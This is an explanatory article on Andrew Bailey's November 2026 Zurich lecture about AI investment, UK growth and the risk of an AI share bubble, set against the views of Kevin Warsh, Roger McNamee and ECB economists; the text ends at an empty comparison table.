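# Andrew Bailey's November 2026 speech on AI, the UK economy and the risk of a bubble

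## The speech, the speaker and the Bank of England's duties

On Monday 9 November 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, gave a public lecture at the University of Zurich titled "Central Bank independence in today's world". The Bank, the United Kingdom's central bank, sets interest rates and guards against breakdowns in the financial system. Its independence means that it can make such decisions without asking ministers first. In part of the lecture, Bailey described artificial intelligence (AI) as both a help to the UK economy and a risk to financial stability, which is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep serving households and firms through a shock.

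### A lecture on independence

The Swiss Institute of International Studies (SIAF, from its German initials), which runs a lecture series at the university, hosted the speech. The three-sentence abstract on its event page, *Andrew Bailey*, does not mention AI. The organisers wrote that central bank independence is "a critical institutional foundation of macroeconomic policy" and that Bailey would discuss what current conditions mean for it. The Bank of England published the text of his speech the same day.

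The lecture came a few days after a fall in AI shares, but Bailey had been making similar remarks for months. At the end of August he warned the G20 group of large economies about the newest AI models, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. On 1 October Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported his warning that the AI boom could bring market shocks. In mid-October he called the UK economy more resilient than expected, amid signs of AI investment, according to Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026). It is unclear from SIAF's earlier notice when he chose AI as his subject, because the notice gave the day and the lecture hall but no title yet, and said only that he would assess "Europe's economic challenges".

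Central bank independence was an even more consistent theme of Bailey's year. In April, at Columbia University in New York, Bailey (2026), in *Central bank independence*, called the concept "incomplete and hence more challenged". He returned to it in September at a London School of Economics conference, and OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks, listed him as a speaker for a 21 October discussion titled *Central bank independence in an era of financial instability* (2026). On 24 September the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that questions the governor, announced an inquiry into whether the 1997 arrangements still suit the country, in *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026).

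EconoTimes, a financial news site, gives a good outline of the whole lecture in *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Besides AI, Bailey talked about financial regulation. He said that fading memories of the financial crisis add to the pressure to relax the rules that followed it. He admitted that Britain's rules are imperfect but credited the reforms with helping the system through recent shocks. He also talked about the wars in Europe and the Middle East, which tend to raise prices and weaken economic activity at once. He argued that such hard conditions strengthen the case for independent central banks, provided that they serve the whole population and answer to it.

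Bailey also called for more testing of AI models before and after release, and for better systems to report, monitor and investigate incidents. He said testing might show that people need more ways to step in and overrule AI systems, and he linked public trust in AI to that ability. He said he was optimistic about AI, digital technology and robotics because they could let economies produce more and grow faster for longer.

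Press reports gave a narrower picture of the lecture. In *Bailey warns AI may not 'live up' to market expectations*, published in the London newspaper City AM, Alencar (2026) described the address as focused on the threat of AI to financial stability. That is a fair account of the news in the lecture but less fair to the whole, because AI was one of several current pressures on central banks that Bailey discussed.

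### The speaker

Bailey joined the Bank of England in 1985 from a research post at the London School of Economics, and has described himself as an economic historian before that. He still draws on history in his speeches. He opened his September lecture with a letter that an aide to George Washington wrote in 1780, and in Zurich he used electricity and Netscape, the leading web browser of the 1990s, as examples when discussing AI.

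Bailey had worked on both of the lecture's subjects at the Bank, where he ran the division that analyses the international economy and later the Special Resolution Unit, which deals with failing banks. He was also chief cashier. He led the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and how markets operate, from 2016, and has been governor of the Bank since March 2020.

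### Interest rates and the Monetary Policy Committee

Bailey (2026) says in *The institutional form of independent central banks* that central banks exist to protect two public goods, stable money and a resilient financial system. The Bank of England has a separate committee for each, and the governor chairs both.

The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) is responsible for keeping money stable, and sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2%. Its main tool is Bank Rate, the interest the Bank pays commercial banks on the money they keep with it. When Bank Rate goes up, mortgages and business loans cost more and savings earn more, so people and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. From 2009 the committee also bought bonds with newly created money to push down longer-term interest rates, and it later reduced those holdings. In November 2026 it raised Bank Rate to 4% (Bank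 of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026).

The government gave the Bank the power to set interest rates in 1997. Ministers still choose the inflation target, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee decides how to reach it. According to the Treasury Committee, inflation has averaged 2.5% a year since then, compared with 7.3% between 1967 and 1997, though it has been above target for most of the past five years.

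AI matters to this committee because it could change how much the economy is able to produce. In *Global economic outlook panel*, remarks given in Washington in October 2025, Bailey (2025) said that the "natural territory" of monetary policy is to respond to changes in demand, with the supply side of the economy moving slowly in the background. A supply shock is a change in what the economy can produce. If the only baker in a town buys an oven that bakes twice as fast, there is more bread and no reason for it to cost more. If a flood closes the mill, there is less bread and the price goes up. The flood is harder for a central bank to deal with, because higher interest rates can hold down the price only by making the town even poorer.

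EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports that Bailey, speaking in Zurich, contrasted AI, as a boost to the economy, with the wars, as a drag on it. But spending on AI adds to demand before it adds to what the economy can produce. A law firm that buys AI software and pays consultants to install it adds to demand now, while the extra output comes later, if it comes. An interest-rate setter who sees strong activity therefore has to judge how much of it is new spending, which can push prices up, and how much is new capacity, which lets the economy grow without that pressure.

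### Crises and the Financial Policy Committee

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the whole UK financial system and acts on them. For instance, it can make banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, so that losses fall on shareholders before they reach depositors. Unlike the MPC, which has a 2% inflation target, the FPC has no single numerical target. Its successes are also hard to show, because they are crises that did not happen.

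Share prices matter to this committee because a sudden fall could harm people other than the investors who overpaid, including banks that lent against the shares, pension funds, and firms that need to borrow in the same month. The committee is not responsible for deciding what a technology company is worth, and investors who overpay mostly hurt themselves.

A share's valuation is its price relative to the company's current or expected profits. Suppose a café makes a profit of £50,000 a year and its owner sells it for £500,000. The buyer has paid ten times its annual profit and, at that rate, will get the money back in ten years. A buyer who pays £2 million has paid forty times its annual profit, and must believe that the café will do far better in future. That price may be right if, for example, a new railway station is being built next door, but the buyer has more to lose if the extra customers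 come later than expected.

A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what the assets' future income can support, which ends in a sharp fall. For example, a house that brings in £12,000 a year in rent might sell for £240,000. If rents stay the same but the price climbs to £600,000 because each buyer expects to sell for more, the price depends entirely on finding another buyer, and it falls when there isn't one. Bubbles are hard to identify because nobody can observe future income. At the time, someone who paid £600,000 because rents were about to triple would look the same as someone who was only counting on a higher resale price. Bailey made roughly this point when he said that "bubble spotting is an imprecise science".

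Many of these companies are hyperscalers, the few that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. AI needs the same kind of buildings, filled with more expensive chips, and the industry is borrowing part of the money for them. By early October, as Dina reported, the Bank of England was pointing to about $450 billion of AI debt issued in 2026. Debt concerns the FPC more directly than share prices do, because a lender who is not repaid may be a bank or an insurer with obligations of its own.

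The same committee also deals with the risk of cyber-attacks, because an attack that stopped a large bank from making payments would leave wages and rents unpaid, regardless of stock market conditions.

### Bailey's post at the Financial Stability Board

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20. The FSB cannot make law. Its members agree on common standards and recommendations, and each country decides how to implement them, so the chair's influence comes largely from persuading members and setting the agenda.

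Bailey's post at the FSB explains why a British governor talks so much about companies that are mostly American. Pension savers in Leeds own shares in firms listed in New York, and a criminal in one country can use an AI model built in California to break into a bank in another. Bailey told the G20 in August that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald reported. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. No national regulator can keep such a risk out by tightening its own rules, which is the usual argument for a body like the FSB.

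### Three claims about AI

Bailey made three claims about AI and the economy in Zurich, and he did not put them all with the same firmness.

Bailey said AI investment is already helping the UK and is one reason economic activity has held up better than expected. He pointed to business services, where firms such as consultants and accountants sell to other firms. But as EconoTimes noted, he didn't estimate how much money was involved or how much growth it had produced. The effect he described could therefore be large or very small.

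Bailey said that AI assets may be overpriced because investors might expect too much, expect it too soon, or price rival companies as if all of them could succeed. He did not say that a bubble exists, and he gave no date or size for a fall. Because he did not predict a crash, a further rise in AI shares would not refute him. He made only the weaker claim that the risk is large enough for the people in charge of financial stability to prepare for.

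Bailey also said that frontier AI has raised the risk of cyber-attacks. According to EconoTimes, he described this as adding to a danger that central banks already face, and kept it separate from the risks in share prices. The cyber risk could be higher even if every AI company were worth what investors were paying for it.

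## Bailey's case that the gains are real and the prices may be wrong

Bailey thinks that a technology can be very useful and still be a bad investment at the wrong price. In November 2025, a year before the Zurich lecture, he told reporters that there could be an AI bubble even though AI would probably raise productivity a lot. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025) quotes him as saying it was "perfectly possible and perfectly consistent" that AI could be the next big source of productivity growth. He was unsure how much money investors would make from AI, but much surer of its potential.

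In Zurich he made this argument more fully. He began with what AI is doing for the British economy now and what it may do later, then listed the ways investors could still be paying too much.

### Spending now and productivity later

UK activity had held up better than expected, which Bailey attributed partly to AI investment, particularly in business services. The spending itself supports activity, whether or not the AI systems ever pay for themselves.

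He was more tentative about productivity, meaning how much people produce in an hour of work. According to EconoTimes, he said that AI, digital technology and robotics could speed up productivity growth and raise sustainable growth rates in many economies. An economy's sustainable growth rate is roughly how fast it can grow without pushing up inflation. That rate stays higher only if improvements keep coming. If new software lets a firm do 5% more work per hour, for example, the firm's output rises once and then stays at the new level.

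Bailey expects more gains because he sees AI as a general-purpose technology. In *Can AI make cutlery?*, a speech to Sheffield's Cutlers' Feast in May 2026, he defined this as a technology that is useful across the whole economy, improves over time and makes other inventions possible. His examples included the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but he excluded steel because it is a product. The idea comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, and the wealth manager HB Wealth (2026) calls the link with other inventions the most crucial part of their definition. That link is also a reason the gains can take time, because people first have to come up with the other inventions.

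If the productivity gains arrive, they would be a good supply shock and would work against the bad ones from the wars in Europe and the Middle East. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* reports that Bailey has called Britain's lack of growth a "critical" question and suggested that the country's hopes of growth depend on productivity gains from AI. But strong AI spending in 2026 is poor evidence that those gains are coming, because firms would spend just as much on systems that later disappointed them.

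### How investors can lose on a technology that works

Bailey's good news about the economy and his warning about share prices can both be true. The economy gains when people use AI to get more done, but shareholders gain only if the company keeps enough of the resulting money as profit and they did not pay too much for the shares.

Suppose five companies sell very similar AI tools to British accountants. They undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the tools. The accountants finish their work sooner and charge their clients less, while the five companies make almost no profit. Their shareholders would be disappointed even though the tools did everything the companies had promised.

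Spending that turns out to be a mistake can also benefit the economy. The builders of a data centre keep their wages even if the owner never earns back its cost. The economist Duncan Weldon writes that the big technology firms' "investment binges" might be excessive but have been a useful source of demand over the last two years.

The two claims are still connected, though. High share prices help AI companies raise money for data centres and chips, and some of that money becomes other firms' sales. If prices fell a long way, the companies would probably spend less, and the support for UK activity that Bailey described could weaken too. Weldon similarly writes that the end of any boom tends to be painful for everyone, including people who never benefited from it.

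### Returns that investors overestimate

Bailey's simplest reason for thinking prices might be wrong is that investors may expect AI companies to earn more than they ever will. In earlier remarks that City AM reported, he said investors could "overvalue the whole thing". In Zurich he added that this could happen even if AI produces useful results.

According to Alencar, Bailey said that financial markets overvalue uncertain future returns because doing so is essential to taking risks. An investor who paid only for guaranteed profits would never have financed a power station or a railway.

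This part of the argument is hard to test because the profits in question lie years ahead, and investors can underestimate them as well as overestimate them. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), a short staff analysis, found that AI's effect on the economy might be large enough to justify the high prices, but that several factors made this uncertain. Bailey could base his warning on that uncertainty alone.

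### Late returns and the example of electricity

Bailey said that returns from AI may also match investors' expectations "but they take longer to be realised than predicted", and gave "Edison and electricity" as his example.

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began supplying power to lower Manhattan in 1882. Economic historians estimate that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share reached about half around 1919.

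Factory buildings caused much of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to switch to electricity often just replaced the engine with one large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This usually required a new layout and often a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. American manufacturing productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, about forty years after Pearl Street opened.

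Firms using AI may face a similar delay. A bank that gives its staff an AI assistant but changes nothing else is like the factory with one big motor. Delays cost investors the returns they could have earned elsewhere. Companies that borrowed are worse off because they have to repay their loans on schedule.

The example doesn't show that AI will take forty years, and Bailey said there were "good reasons to believe that the world moves faster now". AI reaches users through computers and networks they already have, whereas electricity companies first had to lay cables.

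The example also only partly supports the point Bailey used it to make. Electricity took forty years to make factories much more productive, but the companies that sold electrical equipment earned money sooner, because people were buying electric light from the start. Edison's business became part of General Electric in 1892, well before most factories had converted, and General Electric prospered for most of the following century. Electricity is therefore strong evidence that an economy can be slow to benefit from a new technology, but weaker evidence that shareholders in the companies supplying it will have to wait.

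### Netscape and the pricing of every firm as a winner

Bailey's other historical example was about competition. He said investors could price rival AI companies as if all of them would succeed, and he cited Netscape as a company that looked like a winner and then lost.

Netscape released its web browser in late 1994, and within months it was the most popular one. The company sold shares to the public in August 1995 at $28 each, before it had made a profit, and they ended their first day above $58. In the same month Microsoft released a rival browser, Internet Explorer, which it later included free with Windows. By the end of 1998 Microsoft had taken the lead, and Netscape had agreed to sell itself to the internet provider AOL. AOL stopped supporting Netscape's browser in 2008.

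If several companies are competing for one market and investors price each as if it will win, the prices cannot all be right. Someone who buys shares in every company still overpays, because the total is too high whoever wins. But if ten companies each have a one in ten chance of winning a huge market and investors price them accordingly, nine can fail without anybody having overpaid. Bailey's argument therefore depends on his claim that investors are pricing every company as a winner, which Netscape's failure cannot establish.

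AI might also have several winners, just as Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run large cloud businesses. Bailey has acknowledged that many of the big AI companies are already generating cash, which was not true of Netscape when it went public. He added that "it doesn't mean they'll all be winners", according to eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause 'Mass Unemployment'*.

Netscape is a slightly awkward example of investors losing money. Microsoft beat it while internet shares were still rising, more than a year before they crashed in 2000, so the crash did not cause its defeat. AOL agreed to buy Netscape for about $4.2 billion in AOL shares, more than Netscape's market value after its first day of trading. People who bought early and sold in time did well despite Netscape's defeat, but those who kept their AOL shares through the crash did much worse.

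Edison's career might have been a better example for Bailey here. Electricity changed the world, but Edison built his network on direct current, which could not travel far at the voltages of the time. He lost to rivals who used alternating current, and direct current became a sideline.

### Public trust and the value of AI companies

Bailey's remaining reason was that the public might stop trusting AI. If an AI system gave dangerous advice in several hospitals before anyone noticed, other hospitals might switch off similar systems, and politicians might restrict them. The companies that make these systems would then lose sales, and their shares would fall, even though the technology was no less capable than before.

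Distrust is more a future risk than a mistake in today's prices. An investor could judge the profits, the timing and the competition correctly and still lose money because of it. It is also the risk that companies and governments can do most to reduce. EconoTimes reports that Bailey expected distrust to affect asset values until authorities and businesses dealt with its causes.

Bailey thought that trust in AI depends on people being able to step in reliably when a system goes wrong. "AI will succeed as a tool of humans," he said. On this view, checks on AI models protect AI companies' future sales as well as the public. He argued that protecting trust ties commercial success more closely to public policy.

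Shareholders may not find this so obvious. A company that delays a product for more testing bears the cost of the delay alone, while the trust it protects also benefits its rivals. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the caution to others. That is a good argument for common rules or tests, but it also means that concern for share prices may not produce them.

### From wrong prices to financial stability

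Bailey said these possibilities create risks to financial stability even leaving aside cyber-attacks. The risks could also occur together. If returns come late, weaker companies may run out of money before those returns arrive, and investors would discover they had priced too many firms as winners. A loss of public trust could delay returns for the whole industry. Investors who have allowed for each of these risks separately may not have allowed for all of them in the same year.

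Still, overpriced shares mostly hurt their owners, unless lenders have money at stake or trouble at one company quickly spreads to others. Bailey had raised the risk of such spread by the start of September, when he warned that concentrated and intertwined AI investments could lead to a fall in prices, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. AI companies are intertwined when they own stakes in one another or depend on one another for sales.

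### How the argument developed

Bailey had made most of the price argument before November. In the earlier remarks that City AM reported, he said that investors could get AI prices "wrong in a number of ways".

In an essay mainly about the technology, which the Bank published on 30 September, Bailey called the risks of frontier AI models "real and increasingly significant" (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). He also wrote that society should "unequivocally" keep the ability to intervene in how AI systems operate, as Dina reported.

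The BBC interviewed Bailey the next day and asked whether an AI bubble could burst. He replied that there could be "some correction of asset prices at some point", without saying that there was a bubble. He said that everybody was "currently priced to be a winner" but that "not everybody always wins", and gave the example of Netscape, which he described as the first market leader in internet search. Netscape was known for its browser, and the popular search sites before Google included Yahoo and AltaVista. The mistake barely affects his argument, because Google later overtook both sites.

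In Zurich, Bailey used public trust to connect the essay, which was about keeping human control over AI, with the interview, which was about overpriced shares. He argued that if people lose control of AI, they may stop trusting it, and the shares may then fall. He also said more about timing than he had before, using electricity as the example.

### The caveat and the headlines

Bailey cautioned in Zurich that "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science". That imprecision also means nobody can confidently rule a bubble out, so his caveat does not support the view that AI shares are fairly priced.

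Some headlines were less careful. City AM's was that AI may not "live up" to market hype, and Alencar's opening sentence had Bailey warning that AI "may not live up to market expectations". In the fuller quotation further down the article, Bailey says that "the timing may not live up to market expectations", just after saying that the returns themselves might be good. The short version turns a warning about delay into a warning about the technology. It has some basis, because Bailey said separately that investors might overestimate returns, but City AM was not quoting that remark.

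Coverage of the October interview similarly strengthened Bailey's wording. He told the BBC that the Bank expected "some shocks" to markets, but The News International published the story under the headline *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

Other editors chose headlines about the gains. The day after the lecture, the headline of Investment Week's *BoE’s Bailey* (2026) was that AI investment was already helping the UK economy. That was accurate, but the headline left out Bailey's warning about the price of AI shares.

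## The rival views that prices are justified or that a bubble already exists

Bailey would not say whether AI shares are in a bubble, but others have taken firmer positions on the boom. Kevin Warsh, who took over the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, earlier in 2026, expects AI to bring more jobs and prosperity. Roger McNamee, who invested in Google and Facebook, thinks the AI industry's finances could damage the whole economy. Some European officials accept that AI is useful but worry that most of the investment is happening outside Europe.

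### Warsh's hopes for growth

Warsh and Bailey sat on the same panel this summer at the European Central Bank's (ECB) annual conference in Sintra, Portugal. Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) quotes Warsh as saying "We are in the first to second inning of this revolution" (a baseball game has nine innings). He added that nobody at the birth of the internet knew it would create 1.5 million jobs for Uber drivers.

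He also thought the United States would probably be a "big winner in the medium-term", according to ABC Audio's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely ‘big winner’ in AI race* (2026). He guessed that if business surveys still found AI to be "no big deal", they would find "quite the opposite" in six months, by January 2027.

In a speech in San Francisco on 16 November, a week after Bailey's lecture, Warsh argued that AI could speed up invention itself, so that improvements keep arriving faster than they used to. Growth could then remain "substantially higher than the long-run average", he said (quoted in Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

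All of this is about the economy, and Warsh has not argued that AI shares are worth their current prices. He has become more careful on the subject since July, and in October he said the path to AI's wealth might be "very bumpy" (ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026)). In San Francisco he described three possible futures, which he called illustrations and not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best one, productivity rises and both workers and owners benefit. In another, growth is high but automation leaves many people without jobs. In the worst for investors, returns disappoint after years of heavy spending, share prices fall and the economy slows.

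That last scenario is very close to Bailey's warning. The two men largely agree that investors could be overpaying, and they differ mainly in how much growth they expect from AI.

### Sales and profits

The best evidence that the boom is sound is the amount customers are spending. In his August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) cited reports that the two leading AI labs were selling tokens at a rate of more than $100 billion a year. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, and customers pay by the token. Sales had grown by more than 500% in a year, so the annual rate was probably below $17 billion twelve months earlier.

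The software developer Simon Willison argued in a 2026 blog post that OpenAI and Anthropic had found "product-market fit", meaning that many customers want their products enough to pay for them. He pointed to stories of companies surprised by how much their staff were spending on AI, and to strong rumours that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter. The rumours are weak evidence, but the spending is better evidence because a company that got nothing from an expensive tool could stop its staff using it.

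Investors who expect demand to keep growing also point to falling costs. At a May panel on financial manias, a speaker from the investment firm ARK said that technologies planted in the 20 years before the dot-com crash had been "germinating" ever since, and argued that demand picks up as a new technology gets cheaper, according to a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026). Higher demand doesn't guarantee higher revenue, though. If a lab halves its price, its revenue rises only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens. So far they seem to be doing so, since the figures Warsh cited are in dollars.

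Profits have risen too. Warsh said that companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American firms, had made over 20% more profit than a year earlier. A few years of growth like that can make an expensive share look reasonable. If a share costs forty times annual profit per share and profits grow by 20% a year, the same price will be about nineteen times profit after four years.

But some of those profits come from the boom itself. Suppose a cloud company pays $60 million for chips that cost the chipmaker $20 million to produce. The chipmaker reports a $40 million profit this year. The cloud company spreads the $60 million over five years, so it deducts only $12 million from this year's profit. Their combined profits go up by $28 million before anyone has paid to use the chips. When the cloud company stops buying, the chipmaker's profit disappears, but the cloud company's yearly deductions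 continue.

Warsh admitted in the same speech that it is "not obvious where the returns on capital will land", or when. He listed AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers as early candidates to receive them, and asked how much would later go to their customers instead. An investor who buys shares in any of these companies is betting on how much of the returns it will keep.

### The pace of AI progress

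Fast technical progress is another reason to expect sales to keep growing. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released unusually good evidence of it: the company's own record of how well its models predict the next token in text. AI companies first train a model to make these predictions on a huge collection of text, which they call pretraining, and later teach it to hold conversations or reason at length. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the later methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining.

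The record uses a measure called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They take the natural logarithm of that probability and remove the minus sign. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30, so a lower score is better. They do the same for every token in a text and average the scores.

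OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, and the company has now got below 0.8. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A model that scores 0.76 gives it about 47%. These steps look small, but Pachocki says a model at roughly that level started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

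*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's score to 0.76 at the old rate, but would need about one year at the new rate. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of further advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

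The steep part of the record covers less than a year, and the measurement is in some doubt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, starting with GPT-4o, and that the scores may not correct for this. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts that, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, however, provides separate evidence of acceleration, with strong signs of faster progress on three of four measures of what models can do. Epoch's researchers attribute this mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

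These numbers are harder to turn into a share price. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Its products improved a great deal in those years because of better training after the pretraining stage. An investor who watched only log-perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

Faster progress can also hurt the companies that pay for it, because a model that cost billions to train goes out of date sooner. Warsh asked whether the price of older models' tokens would fall until it barely covered the cost of producing them. Pachocki published the figures to help labs agree on safety measures, including ways to pace AI development together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. If it does, labs could deliberately slow the progress that some investors are counting on.

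Share prices might fall even if AI succeeded completely. Reuters reported that one fear at Sintra was that machines would replace so many workers that people would have less to spend, causing a recession that would weaken the case for the original investment. Torsten Slok of Apollo, an investment firm, told the central bankers that AI would affect financial stability whether it overdelivered or underdelivered.

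### McNamee's case that a bubble is building

McNamee (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, an essay published by the news site The Nerve on 23 October. According to the full headline, a "real, and dangerous, financial bubble" is building. McNamee writes that AI "may one day be transformative", but thinks that today's technology is far from that point and that the industry has already spent too much for its finances to work.

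McNamee asks why there seem to be no business customers who pay more for AI than it costs the seller to provide. The growing sales that Willison and Warsh describe don't fully answer his question, because a company can sell a great deal at a loss. The answer also depends on which costs he means. A lab might charge enough to cover the electricity and chips it uses to answer a customer's questions, and still lose money after paying to train the model. In that case, customers could value the product, as Willison says, even though the business loses money, as McNamee says. A profitable year at Anthropic, with training costs included, would be strong evidence against McNamee's view.

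McNamee is less convincing when he says that the promised benefits of larger training sets and data centres "have yet to materialise". The log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published a month after his essay are evidence against this, as are the mathematical results that Pachocki mentioned. McNamee's argument about productivity is stronger, because he cites surveys of businesses that have waited longer than expected for the gains.

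He also suggests that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may be a dead end because they work with probabilities and will always make some errors. How much this matters depends on the job. A programmer can test AI-written code and throw away what doesn't work, but a hospital can't take back a wrong dose that a patient has already taken. Errors could therefore keep AI out of some profitable markets without making it a dead end.

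His strongest argument is that past choices have set the hurdle for financial success "impossibly high", however good any company's products are. His main example is Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public and, he writes, could seek a valuation above $2 trillion. At twenty times annual profit, a company worth $2 trillion would have to make a profit of $100 billion a year. The two leading labs' combined sales were running at about that rate, before costs, when Warsh spoke in August. If sales kept growing sixfold every year, Anthropic could reach that profit soon, but very few businesses of that size grow so fast for long. "Impossibly" is still too strong, because nobody knows how large the market will become.

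McNamee calls the share sale a chance for existing investors to "cash out" rather than for new ones to get rich. Early investors can usually sell once a company is listed, so their chance to do so is weak evidence about whether the price is justified. Google's early backers could also sell after its shares were listed in 2004, and people who bought shares then and kept them did extremely well.

He advises us to "cut our losses" and do what we can to protect ourselves. Bailey is also worried about the financial system, but he hasn't suggested that the economy would be better off without the investment.

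### Why ECB economists expect a fall either way

Several people at Sintra cited past booms but did not go as far as McNamee. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said the internet had turned out better than anyone imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble". The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, wrote that the scale and pace of the AI boom resembled those of earlier booms that ended badly.

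Five ECB economists, writing in a personal capacity, developed this comparison in August in *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that a "correction of current stock market valuations is likely". They don't say that a bubble exists, but they think investors should expect a fall even if today's prices are completely rational.

The economists start with the CAPE ratio, which compares share prices with companies' average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. For large American companies, it is near its record high. They take two existing explanations of why shares rose and then fell during earlier technological revolutions, including railways, electricity and the internet, and sketch what each would mean for prices, without building a statistical forecast from the ratio.

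The first explanation, from a 2009 paper by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, is that rational investors will pay more for a share when nobody knows how productive a new technology will be. They can lose no more than the price of the share but might gain many times that. The ECB economists use this to explain how the chipmaker Nvidia's share price could rationally rise twentyfold from 2022.

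At this stage an investor can also spread the risk. If AI fails while few firms use it, their shares in supermarkets and banks are unaffected. But once supermarkets and banks depend on AI too, its failure would hurt nearly everything the investor owns. Investors then want a higher return for the risk, so they pay less for the same profits.

The effect can be large. If a share earns £5 a year indefinitely and investors want a 5% return, they will pay £100 for it. If they start to want 8%, they will pay only £62.50, even if profits are unchanged. Profit per share would have to rise by 60%, to £8, to keep the price at £100. AI adoption should raise profits, which would work against this effect. In the ECB economists' sketches, prices hold up if profits grow fast enough, but they say that the higher required return has tended to outweigh profit growth in the past.

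In the second explanation, overconfident investors create a bubble, and prices can then fall even further when their confidence goes.

I'd expect a fall under the second explanation more readily than under the first.

If rational investors could see a fall coming, they would sell today, and the price would already be lower. Andersson and colleagues write that people can identify these patterns only "with hindsight", which is hard to reconcile with calling a correction likely. The revolutions they list all involved famous crashes, so a fairer test would include useful technologies whose shares rose and stayed up.

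Their figures on who would lose money are firmer, because they come from records of what investment funds own and who owns the funds. Euro area households hold about €440 billion in US technology shares, roughly €1,250 a person, mostly through funds that track a stock index. Many may not realise how much of their money depends on a few companies. Insurers and pension funds hold about as much, according to *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts*.

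Funds can also make a fall in share prices worse. When savers withdraw money, a fund has to sell shares to pay them, which lowers prices and can frighten other savers into withdrawing too. Andersson and colleagues add that governments and central banks have less room to limit the damage than they had after the dot-com crash. European shares are cheaper than American ones, but the two markets have usually moved together.

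### Doubts about who gets the gains

A country can also miss out on a boom that is sound. At Sintra, Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, acknowledged that Europe is behind in AI investment and has few of the leading companies. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) reported her saying that Europe and the United States were "sort of hostage to each other". Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, has warned that the concentration of AI activity in the United States and China may limit investment in the euro area, according to Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*.

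Lagarde and Lane were talking about the euro area, but Britain also buys most of its advanced chips and leading AI models from abroad. Suppose a company builds a £100 million data centre in Wales and spends £70 million of that on imported equipment. Investment in Britain rises by £100 million, but the building work and other local spending add only £30 million to GDP. If the owner is American, most of the later profits also go to shareholders in the US.

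The main reply is that a country can gain a lot from a technology it doesn't own. British firms benefited from spreadsheets and search engines without owning Microsoft or Google. If AI companies compete hard and keep prices low, a law firm in Manchester gains as much from a cheap AI tool as one in Boston. And if McNamee is right that AI companies charge less than their costs, their investors are paying part of British customers' bills, which would benefit Britain until the money ran out and prices rose.

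### Where the views differ

Disagreements over policy don't closely follow disagreements over prices. Warsh's colleagues have said AI spending is adding to demand and some costs, and he called their debate "one of the good family fights", according to Axios' *Warsh* (2026). Lagarde, who worries that Europe has too little AI investment, has also called for controls on AI modelled on Cold War arms agreements.

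| View | Growth | Share prices | Contagion | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
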